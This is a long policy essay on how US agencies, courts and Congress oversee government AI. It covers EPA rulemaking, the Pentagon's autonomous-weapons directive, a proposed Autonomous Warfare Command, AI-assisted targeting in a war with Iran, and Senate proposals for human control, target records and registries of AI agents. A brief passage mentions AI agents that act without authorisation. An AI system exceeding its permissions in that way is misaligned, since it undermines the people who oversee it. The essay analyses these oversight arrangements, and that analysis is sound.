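Scientists who work closely with the people writing a rule may well be more useful to them, but Wagner found that the EPA already mixes scientists with lawyers, economists and sometimes appointees from the start of a rule, which makes it nearly impossible to trace who influenced the science. A separate research office, since eliminated, gave some scientists a little distance from the rule-writers. It also housed the programme that assesses the health effects of chemicals for the EPA and other state and federal agencies. Harvard EELP's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* describes that programme's future as unclear.

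Zeldin also wants to make the United States "the artificial intelligence capital of the world", and the EPA is changing pollution rules in ways that would help. Daly (2026) reports in *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* that the agency has proposed to stop requiring states to notify the public and invite comments before they issue air pollution permits for data centres and other industrial sites, though states could still choose to do so. In *AI data centers are trying to avoid accountability*, the campaign group Earthjustice opposes another proposal, which it says would let data centres' backup generators avoid clean air rules. Both proposals concern pollution from data centres and don't regulate how people use AI.

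Wagner complains that the public rarely takes part in public comment. Data centres are an exception, since they have provoked a backlash in towns across the country, so the EPA would be dropping the duty to consult on an issue where people have shown they would respond. The administration has adopted the policy openly, so although it might look like capture, voters who dislike it can at least see whom to blame.

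The EPA's record suggests that the people who command the experts are a bigger danger than the experts are. That doesn't mean experts should be left alone. Career managers altered those chemical assessments, and in Australia a department, not a minister, came up with Robodebt. Somebody voters can remove also has to decide whether to value an illness at $10 million or $40 million. But appointees shouldn't be able to change the chemists' estimate of p and present the result as the chemists' finding.

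### What the courts leave to experts

When somebody sues, judges decide how much an agency's expertise counts. For 40 years they followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new "stationary sources" of pollution in areas with dirty air, but didn't make clear whether a source was one boiler or a whole factory. The EPA chose the whole factory, so a company could install a dirty boiler without a permit if it cut pollution elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court allowed this, holding that judges should accept any reasonable reading of an unclear law by the agency in charge of it.

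Chevron, which supporters often defended as deference to experts, upheld a reading of the law by President Reagan's new appointees at the EPA, who had reversed the agency's earlier one. Anne Gorsuch headed the EPA at the time, and her son Neil, by then a Supreme Court justice, voted to overrule Chevron in 2024.

The Court had already made an exception for very large decisions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The case concerned a 2015 climate rule that set limits for power stations on the assumption that companies would switch from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled six to three that the EPA needed clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine.

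In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Herring fishers had objected to paying for observers on their boats, a charge that the fisheries law didn't plainly authorise. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially where it draws on technical knowledge.

Experts keep more than the headlines about Loper Bright suggested. Congress can still give an agency discretion in so many words. Judges also still uphold an agency's factual findings and policy choices unless these are "arbitrary", which roughly means unsupported or badly explained. Three invented disputes show the difference:

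| Question | Under Chevron | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires "test data" on a chemical. Does an AI model's prediction count? | Any reasonable EPA reading wins | The judge decides |
| Is the model accurate enough for this family of chemicals? | The EPA decides, if it gives good reasons | The same |
| Can the EPA use an old clean air law to limit how many data centres the country builds? | An unclear law might have been enough | The EPA almost certainly needs clear permission from Congress |

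In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce smog that drifts between states because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection properly. The ruling should worry any agency that uses a language model to process public comments. If ten thousand people send the same letter and one engineer points out a mistake in the agency's calculations, the engineer's comment could easily get lost when software groups comments by theme. An expert would know that this comment could lead a court to block the rule. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

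### Deference in exchange for openness

Wagner wants agencies to earn the deference that remains. An agency would separate its scientific findings from its policy choices and briefly explain why the science is reliable. It would also publish records to support the explanation, including a log of any contact with appointees or companies that could have biased the work. Scientific journals similarly publish company-funded research if the authors disclose the funding.

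The agency could decline to do any of this, but judges would defer more to findings that came with good records. Ideally, they would accept findings outright if the agency had met the highest standards. Wagner would have the National Academies, an independent scientific institution, write those standards. She would also have Congress end or sharply limit the secrecy of deliberations about facts.

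She answers several objections:

- *A determined president would ignore it.* Wagner accepts that some would, but an agency that refused to explain its science would be inviting suspicion, and lawyers could use its silence against it.
- *Politicians or companies would take over the standards.* This has already happened once. An order that Trump signed in May 2025 on "gold standard science" lets political officials define scientific integrity, which is why Wagner wants scientists to do it. She would have other disciplines and the public review the standards too, in case the scientists strayed into policy.
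- *Companies would search the records for excuses to sue.* Wagner would pay for public interest groups to take part, and would have judges leave a flawed rule in force while the agency repairs it.
- *Agencies would cheat, or drown in paperwork.* A summary without records could be vague, and records without a summary could bury the important parts, so she asks for both, backed by outside audits. She thinks the work would be bearable because scientists outside government already document their methods.
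- *Nobody will adopt it.* She concedes that the prospects are poor for now, but notes that Congress recently added a duty of scientific integrity to the law on environmental reviews. Republicans might also warm to the idea under a Democratic president.

The last answer is the least convincing, because presidents have the most to lose from a log of their own interference, and the companies that benefit from the present system would lobby to keep it.

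For AI, the log is the most promising part of the proposal. It could record who wrote a prompt, who chose a cutoff and who asked for a different answer, without anyone having to understand the inside of a neural network. The reward, judicial deference, is less suited to AI because it is only valuable to an agency that expects to end up in court. New pollution standards nearly always end up there, but courts rarely review a decision not to inspect a factory, the kind of decision the EPA's waste-site model informs.

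## Can the military oversee its own autonomous AI?

OMB's rules on high-impact AI don't cover weapons. The Pentagon's own rules for these are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before troops use them. All of these officials answer to the defence secretary, so the review works only if one part of the Pentagon is willing to stop another.

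### Which weapons need approval

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator picks the target. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank potential targets and time the shot.

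The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group. A drone sent to destroy six tanks parked behind a certain hill would be semi-autonomous, while one that searches a valley and destroys any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because a model of tank is a class of targets, not a specific group.

Many weapons don't need the senior review:

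- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against incoming missiles and other equipment, while an operator supervises and can intervene.
- Supervised weapons that protect drones and crewless vessels from equipment in the same way.
- Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for defence are sensible because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a dozen missiles, and the missiles carry no people.

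The directive doesn't apply to mines, unarmed drones or cyber weapons, so it wouldn't have required anyone to approve the Cyber Command AI in Rozenshtein's scenario.

### Two rounds of signatures

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
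| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, training and procedures have demonstrably allowed for it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it |
| Faults | The design keeps failures few and limits the damage | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and somebody is monitoring for changes in its data and surroundings |
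| Law | A preliminary legal review | A complete legal review |

At the first stage, the officials also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or seek an operator's input.

Laboratory work and field experiments need no approval, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon revised the directive. But a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because fielding includes any operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon.

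A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change "substantially". It is hard to decide which changes are substantial when engineers may update the software every few weeks. The Army, Navy or other organisation that owns the weapon makes the initial decision on whether it needs another review, and a working group of Pentagon officials advises if asked. Civilian agencies likewise decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and are similarly tempted to avoid scrutiny.

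The deputy defence secretary can waive the requirements "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any one of the four officials who sign the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on these waivers, whereas civilian waivers need renewing every year. It also doesn't define urgency, and in a war officials could plausibly claim an urgent need for almost any weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

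### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The most important of those terms is the standard itself, which requires designers to let a weapon's users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not this phrase. It is unclear who has to exercise the judgment, when, and with how much time or information.

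One commander might watch video of each target and approve every strike. Another might tell a group of drones to attack any air-defence radar they find within a certain area over the next six hours, having decided that civilians don't own such radars. Both have used judgment. The second commander's drones would need senior approval, but the officials reviewing them would have no written standard for how much judgment is enough.

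There is a decent argument for leaving the phrase open, since a weapon that shoots down missiles needs less human attention than one that hunts for people in a city. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision as a Pentagon official, told the news outlet NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. But a requirement is hard to violate if it sets no clear minimum. The Senate's proposed rules would put the phrase into law without explaining it either, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

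Even a Pentagon official seems confused about what the directive requires, telling NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require that. It exists because some weapons choose targets without a person, and it sets out how they can be approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. The official may have meant that people are in the loop in practice, which could be true, but the Pentagon could change its practice without violating the directive.

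Minimising failures is defined as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so someone must also choose what level is acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a weapon will hit the wrong thing, but they can't work out how often is acceptable, any more than the EPA's toxicologists can work out what an illness is worth.

### A review that outsiders can't see

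The full review may have stopped nothing in its first decade. Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered it, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. One possible reason is that the most advanced autonomous weapons were still experiments. Another, according to Lawfare, is that some leaders in the department mistook the process for a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. If so, the directive restrained the military mostly because those leaders misunderstood it.

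DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would have to. There may be good military reasons for this, since a list of approved weapons would interest an enemy. But it means outsiders can't tell whether the review panel rejects half the weapons it sees or approves them all. Weber thought officials kept more secrets than their work required, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true here either.

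The rules may have changed in 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it.

In the memorandum, Trump complains of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but he also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it. He orders a policy for AI in national security systems that follows OMB's civilian rules as closely as is "appropriate". Depending on how officials interpret that word, the Pentagon could have duties to test and assess AI similar to those of civilian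 agencies, or very few.

A good revision would address targeting software. A person using Maven selects each target, so Maven counts at most as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review, however much of the work the software does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this misses where the decision is really made. Software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them could soon do so without a person, and the paper would count such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. The proposal is more convincing because its supporters want the United States to adopt autonomy faster and still think the software needs testing and somebody to answer for it.

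### Three people out of ten

The Chief Digital and AI Office is the main overseer of the Pentagon's non-weapon AI, which makes up most of the AI it has. The office took over responsibility for Maven in 2026. It also runs the department's programme for "Responsible AI", a set of principles and procedures meant to make military AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines that programme's progress.

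The programme isn't going well. In February 2026, three of the ten authorised posts in its own division were filled. A council that brings together the services and other parts of the department to solve problems with Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own AI governance system and struggled to find out what others were doing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the audit. The council is meeting again but still has no charter.

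In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for Responsible AI with 64 tasks. GAO found that 29 were unfinished in April 2026, so the department had completed about 55%. Its targets were 56% by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The department was about a year and a half behind schedule. It was also counting finished tasks without measuring whether they made the AI more trustworthy.

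GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four answered that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, though a system can be well tested under other rules. It is still worrying that three didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system's output. GAO chose the ten cases, so they can't show how common these problems are among the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February.

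The council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office, so his administration's enthusiasm for speed was not the cause. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, had already found in 2024 that the Chief Digital and AI Office was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it then produced the plan. In 2026 the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council defined duties and a schedule and to deal with the staffing. The pattern looks more like neglect than concealment, because nobody's career depended on the council and people dropped it when they were busy.

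The purpose of the programme has changed under Trump. The term "Responsible AI" used to describe the limits the military set on itself. GAO reports that under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, it also means using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military work. Such policies are the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the developer Anthropic.

### Who the AI office works for

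In August 2025 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The office's head had previously reported to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

Supporters of the move expect closer links between the people who research AI and those who use it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thought the troops would take it as a sign that AI wasn't a priority. Both arguments are about how fast the military will adopt AI, and the move's effect on oversight has had less attention.

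Michael promotes AI across the department and, as research chief, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Under the directive, the AI office monitors the AI in these weapons and advises the defence secretary on it. So if its staff find a serious fault, the warning may now have to pass through an official who approved the weapon and wants more of them. Michael might well pass it on, but the move added a layer to the hierarchy, and Downs predicted that bad news gets milder at each layer on its way up.

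Congress could make the head of the AI office report straight to the secretary, as it did with the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. That unit had also reported to the research chief, and senior officials reportedly felt that this had "impeded its influence".

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may be the best-placed checker inside the Pentagon, because the director's office neither buys weapons nor fights with them. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans for major weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard. But small, cheap drones may not be major enough to come under its oversight, in which case the service that wants them does the testing. The office also has no vote in the senior review, though it sits on the working group that advises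 the officials.

### A command with a stake in the answer

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. His reason was that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly to keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own branch of it.

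In the American military, the services, such as the Army and Navy, normally recruit and train people and buy weapons, and combatant commands take those people and weapons to war. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it would do some of both. Special Operations Command is a precedent, and Directive 3000.09 lists it beside the services as a developer of weapons.

Under the directive, whoever develops a weapon also arranges its testing, certifies that its operators are properly trained, and submits it for senior review if it needs one. A combatant commander must use it as approved. With enough service-like authorities, the new command could build a weapon, make the first judgment about whether it is exempt from senior review, and then use it in combat. Senior officials would still have to sign off, but only on the weapons submitted to them.

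A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, and both report directly to Hegseth. A memo they issued on 30 November gives these target dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
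| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs authorisation in law. According to the memo, however, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate.

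That line may describe routine delegation, since secretaries often delegate powers and Hegseth can only hand over those he already has. But if those powers are enough to run most of the command, Congress loses much of its leverage. The command could go ahead even if Congress refused to pass a law, without any of the conditions that a law might have set. The Pentagon doesn't seem to expect a long negotiation, since it plans to pick the commander a week after the deadline for discussing what powers the commander should have.

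There is still a strong case for the command. CSIS describes American efforts to link drones, sensors and weapons as badly fragmented. The Navy, the Air Force and the Army each have their own programme, the Marine Corps has its own Maven licence, and drone makers ship software that works only with their own drones. Ukraine, by contrast, uses its Delta system to link about 400 types of drone. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Drones also keep people out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft.

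Downs would expect this sort of fragmentation from agencies defending their territory. The services have had years to agree on a common system and haven't done so. CSIS wanted a single body in charge, preferably the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation set up in late 2025. The group's first budget was $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much.

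That figure fits Niskanen's theory, but it is weak evidence of self-interest. A military that had watched the war in Ukraine and concluded that it was years behind would also want to spend a great deal quickly. And it was Hegseth who pushed for a new command, which can't have lobbied for itself because it doesn't exist yet.

The better-founded worry is that the new command will be biased when it decides whether a particular job suits an autonomous weapon or a person, and how long a drone may search for targets on its own. Thousands of people there may owe their jobs and promotions to the spread of autonomous weapons, which could bias their answers even if they aren't cynical. Billy Mitchell, Downs's example of a zealot, was right that aircraft would change war. A command full of people like him might be right about drones too, but it would still be a poor judge of when not to use one.

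The services aren't neutral either. Pilots run much of the Air Force, and they have reasons to doubt that a machine could replace a pilot. Leaving autonomy to the services instead of a single command would therefore replace one bias with several others. That is a reason to have people outside the command do the testing and decide which weapons are exempt, no matter who buys the drones.

### What happened in Iran

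The war with Iran is the largest test so far of AI in American targeting. There is strong evidence that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and that American forces struck a girls' school at Minab by mistake early in the war.

The connection between the two is much less certain. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It adds that Anthropic's model Claude "reportedly" helped orchestrate the 1,000 attacks, which could mean anything from summarising intelligence to proposing targets. Neither report establishes that Maven or Claude put the school on a list, or that a person with more time would have noticed the mistake.

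The speed that AI adds matters even if stale data was the cause and an analyst with a paper file could have made the same error. Suppose that one target record in 200 is badly out of date and that nobody catches the errors. A force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days. At 1,000 strikes a day, it will hit about five wrong targets daily. The risk per strike is the same, but there are 50 times as many strikes. If the number of analysts hasn't grown to match, each record also gets less attention.

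Directive 3000.09 probably would not have helped prevent the strike. If a person selected the school as a target, the weapon that hit it was semi-autonomous at most and exempt from senior review. The directive requires someone to monitor the data going into a weapon, but only as a condition of that review.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that the operator and the commanders above them, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. That is better than blaming the computer, but it could also produce what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which an operator who trusted a database entry takes the blame for a record that somebody else should have updated. The people in the chain of command who decided how many targets to strike in a day had more control over the risk than the operator did.

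### Why commanders want weapons that work

An unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who use it, which gives them a reason to care about faulty AI that the officials behind Robodebt never had. Nobody at Human Services received a false debt notice as a result of the department's faulty averaging.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, argued for caution on military grounds that even a general with no interest in civil liberties would have to take seriously. Gallego (2026) warned that hastily revising Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire. It could also lead to the loss of American bases, if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American troops and the government there withdrew its permission. An enemy might therefore try to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

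Horowitz similarly trusts the military to put reliability first, and so is fairly relaxed about the revision. The Pentagon relied on the same idea in its 2022 plan. It expected responsible AI to speed up adoption, because troops hesitate to use a system they don't trust.

This gives the military a better reason to police itself than most civilian agencies have, but the incentive doesn't affect everyone equally. A headquarters that buys drones gets credit when it delivers them, while the troops find out later whether they work. The new command might help here, since the organisation that built a bad weapon would have to fight with it, though its buyers and its drone crews would still be different people.

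But competition also gives militaries a reason to accept less reliable weapons. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every attack. A commander who expects to lose without a new weapon may reasonably accept one that occasionally fails.

Reliability is also different from restraint. A missile that always hits the building on its list is reliable even if the building is a school. Commanders feel the consequences when a mistake kills their own troops or angers an ally, but they feel them much less when the victims live in an enemy country, where the United States has no bases to lose.

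## Can Congress, courts and inspectors check what agencies do with AI?

Commanders and benefits offices suffer little when they mistakenly kill strangers abroad or bill people who owe nothing, so someone outside the agency has to notice and object. In the United States, Congress, the courts, the inspectors general and the GAO mainly do this. They developed their methods when people did the agencies' work.

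### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators or their auditors examine a sample of an agency's work to see whether anything is wrong. With a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and wait until somebody does. Critics had complained that Congress neglected oversight, because members rarely looked for problems in the agencies they funded. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had chosen to rely on fire alarms, which take less effort.

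McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time reviewing agency work that bothers no voter. With alarms, the people who care most do the watching, and a member who responds to one earns a constituent's gratitude. Congress also patrols, and the political scientist Joel Aberbach later found that its committees had been doing much more of it since the 1970s.

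Oversight that relies on victims to raise the alarm works only if they notice the harm, trace it to the agency and reach somebody with the power to act. Robodebt's victims managed the first two, since each got a letter from the department. But the tribunal that agreed with them didn't publish its decisions, so each one alerted only a single household. People living near a waste site that the EPA's model ranks last get no letter, and they may never learn that a model played a part in sending inspectors elsewhere. The families of the girls killed at Minab know what happened but have no member of Congress to complain to.

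Patrols don't depend on complaints, so they can find errors before anyone is harmed, and software can make them easier by recording every case. Suppose again that one targeting record in 200 is badly out of date. An inspector who draws n records at random misses every bad one with probability 0.995ⁿ, which is 61% for 100 records and 5% for 600. Checking 600 records therefore gives a 95% chance of catching at least one bad record, whether the database holds 50,000 records or 50 million.

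But the inspector must be allowed to see the records and must know enough to recognise a bad one. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now depends heavily on the GAO for technical knowledge.

### A box inside a box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who advised the National Security Council under President Biden, calls the worst case a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The inner box is the AI model, whose makers often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. The outer box is the classified work around it, which keeps the public, most of Congress and most judges from learning what the system does.

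Secrecy and opacity each make the other harder to overcome. If a targeting model were opaque but public, researchers could find its errors by running thousands of cases through it, even without understanding how it works. If it were secret but simple, the few people cleared to know about it could find out why it chose a target and judge those reasons. When a model is both secret and opaque, a senator in a secure room can ask a general why the software picked a certain building, but the general may not know.

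Congress gets almost no outside warnings about problems in classified AI programs, apart from leaks. It can still inspect these programs itself, because the armed services and intelligence committees have cleared staff. But there are few such staff, and they can't easily show what they find to an outside engineer.

Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest security AI somewhat like covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. Someone would have to sign off on the decision and inform people outside the executive branch, but nobody would need to understand how the AI works internally. This approach suits a single operation better than software that makes thousands of recommendations a day and changes with every update. Legislators who are told about covert action also can't veto it, although they can cut off its funding later.

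Congress took a small step in this direction in last year's NDAA, the annual law that sets defence policy. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) surveys the law's AI rules. LawAI, a legal research group, counts nearly two dozen, many meant to speed up AI adoption. One orders a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Another makes the Pentagon tell the defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must describe the weapon, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last.

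That is useful, since the directive itself puts no time limit on waivers. But the committees will hear only about weapons for which somebody sought a waiver, and not about those that a military service decided were exempt from review.

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much broader rules in its draft of the next NDAA, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

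The committee wants commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase echoes the title of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June. The draft also repeats the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines two levels by how dangerous the weapon would be if it failed, but not by how much judgment they require. Level 1 means little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 means moderate to high risk.

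The practical duties are clearer. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon, step in or stop it at any stage, and take manual control if an enemy jams it. But these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", so if a drone is built in a way that nobody can recall it, that design can be used as the excuse.

The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data behind each choice of target, the weapon's logic and what the operators did. This is probably the most valuable rule for outsiders, because inspectors can't sample records that nobody kept. Operators, who are the most likely to notice a fault, would get a way to report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful for routine inspections because they reveal a fault before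 it hurts anyone.

The Arms Control Association says the draft would write the Pentagon's existing review into law. It would also change the review in ways that matter:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Three senior officials at each stage | The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defence secretary names, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
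| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years, and it also covers close variants |
| Who answers for realistic testing | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for major weapons, often the service itself for small ones | The director, or the director's designee, for every weapon covered |

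The top row is a step backwards. Under the draft, the signature of the under secretary, Emil Michael, could be enough on its own. The Pentagon could keep all three signatures by choice, but the law wouldn't require them.

The measure in the bottom row would close a gap for cheap drones, but the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two thirds. The committee would be giving the office much more work after it had lost many of its staff.

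It is also unclear whether the review would cover targeting software such as Maven. The draft covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as weapons, but exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", so a Pentagon lawyer could make a decent case for leaving Maven out. The draft also exempts mines, unarmed craft and cyber tools "reasonably judged" to be non-lethal.

The draft forbids the Pentagon from using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose the targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. A clause on monitoring people inside the United States makes an exception for anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it mostly forbids what is already illegal.

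The committee wants a searchable registry of approved AI agents and binding security standards by December 2027. The standards would cover which systems an agent may enter, how to revoke its permissions and what to do when it acts without authorisation. Congress could then expect the Pentagon to say how many AI agents it runs.

### Would the rules slow the forces down?

President Trump has complained of "undue bureaucracy" around military AI, and the House has been more sympathetic to that complaint than the Senate. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) compares the two chambers' bills as a whole, not just their rules on AI, and finds the House consistently friendlier to industry, while the Senate "at times has adopted a more rigid approach".

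Two of the AI rules could cause real delay. The directive exempts early experiments, but the draft would require a team to get a senior official's approval before starting on a prototype. A drone company that redesigns its product every two months could spend much of that time waiting for approval. Approvals would also expire after three years, so weapons would need repeated review. If the Pentagon had, say, 300 weapons to review every three years, and each took a team two weeks, it would need about four teams working on reviews full-time. In October, the GAO found that the Pentagon's AI office couldn't keep even its small Responsible AI division staffed.

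Elsewhere the draft is lenient toward the military. It directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, requires fewer signatures and approves close variants automatically. The delays would come largely from a shortage of reviewers, and Congress could pay for more. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that the act should include strong rules to protect safety and the military's legal obligations.

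None of the committee's rules is law yet. In July Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the NDAA in protest at the war with Iran. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Trump had said he would sign no other bill until a disputed one on voter identification reached him. House leaders arranged to attach that bill to the NDAA, so the fate of rules for autonomous weapons came to depend partly on the dispute over voter identification.

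The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and is still a bill. Its title on research and testing keeps the Senate's plan to improve an alternative route for testing weapons. It also has sections on the testing office's deputy directors, making that office's annual reports available, and autonomy in crewless ships. The rules on human judgment, target records and nuclear launch would belong in a later title, as they did in the Senate's draft. They are best treated as proposals until both chambers pass a text containing them and the president signs it.

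The committee had also acted on a separate command for autonomous weapons more than three months before Hegseth announced his. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes its draft as "permitting" such a command, while the Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require one. The difference matters less than it looks, because Hegseth's team has said he can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

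Congress can also use blunter tools than new rules, such as restricting officials' travel. Field notes that the Senate's version contains many travel restrictions that last until officials meet set objectives, and two of its sections limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering. The penalty is petty, but it falls on one person who can do something about the problem.

### Reports written in five hours

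Congress also orders agencies to report on themselves. The number of reports it requires from the Pentagon grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. If AI cut the time spent on each report from 200 hours to five, as in Michael's example, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 people. The actual saving would be smaller, since most reports surely take less than 200 hours.

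Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon science official, had a short-staffed team try this on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. He said the team told him about a week later that the result was "the best report we've written in the past five years". He didn't say which report it was, and the team was judging its own work. The claim could still be true, because officials often write these documents grudgingly for readers they never meet. A model that reads the original files may also bypass some of the layers of management that soften bad news.

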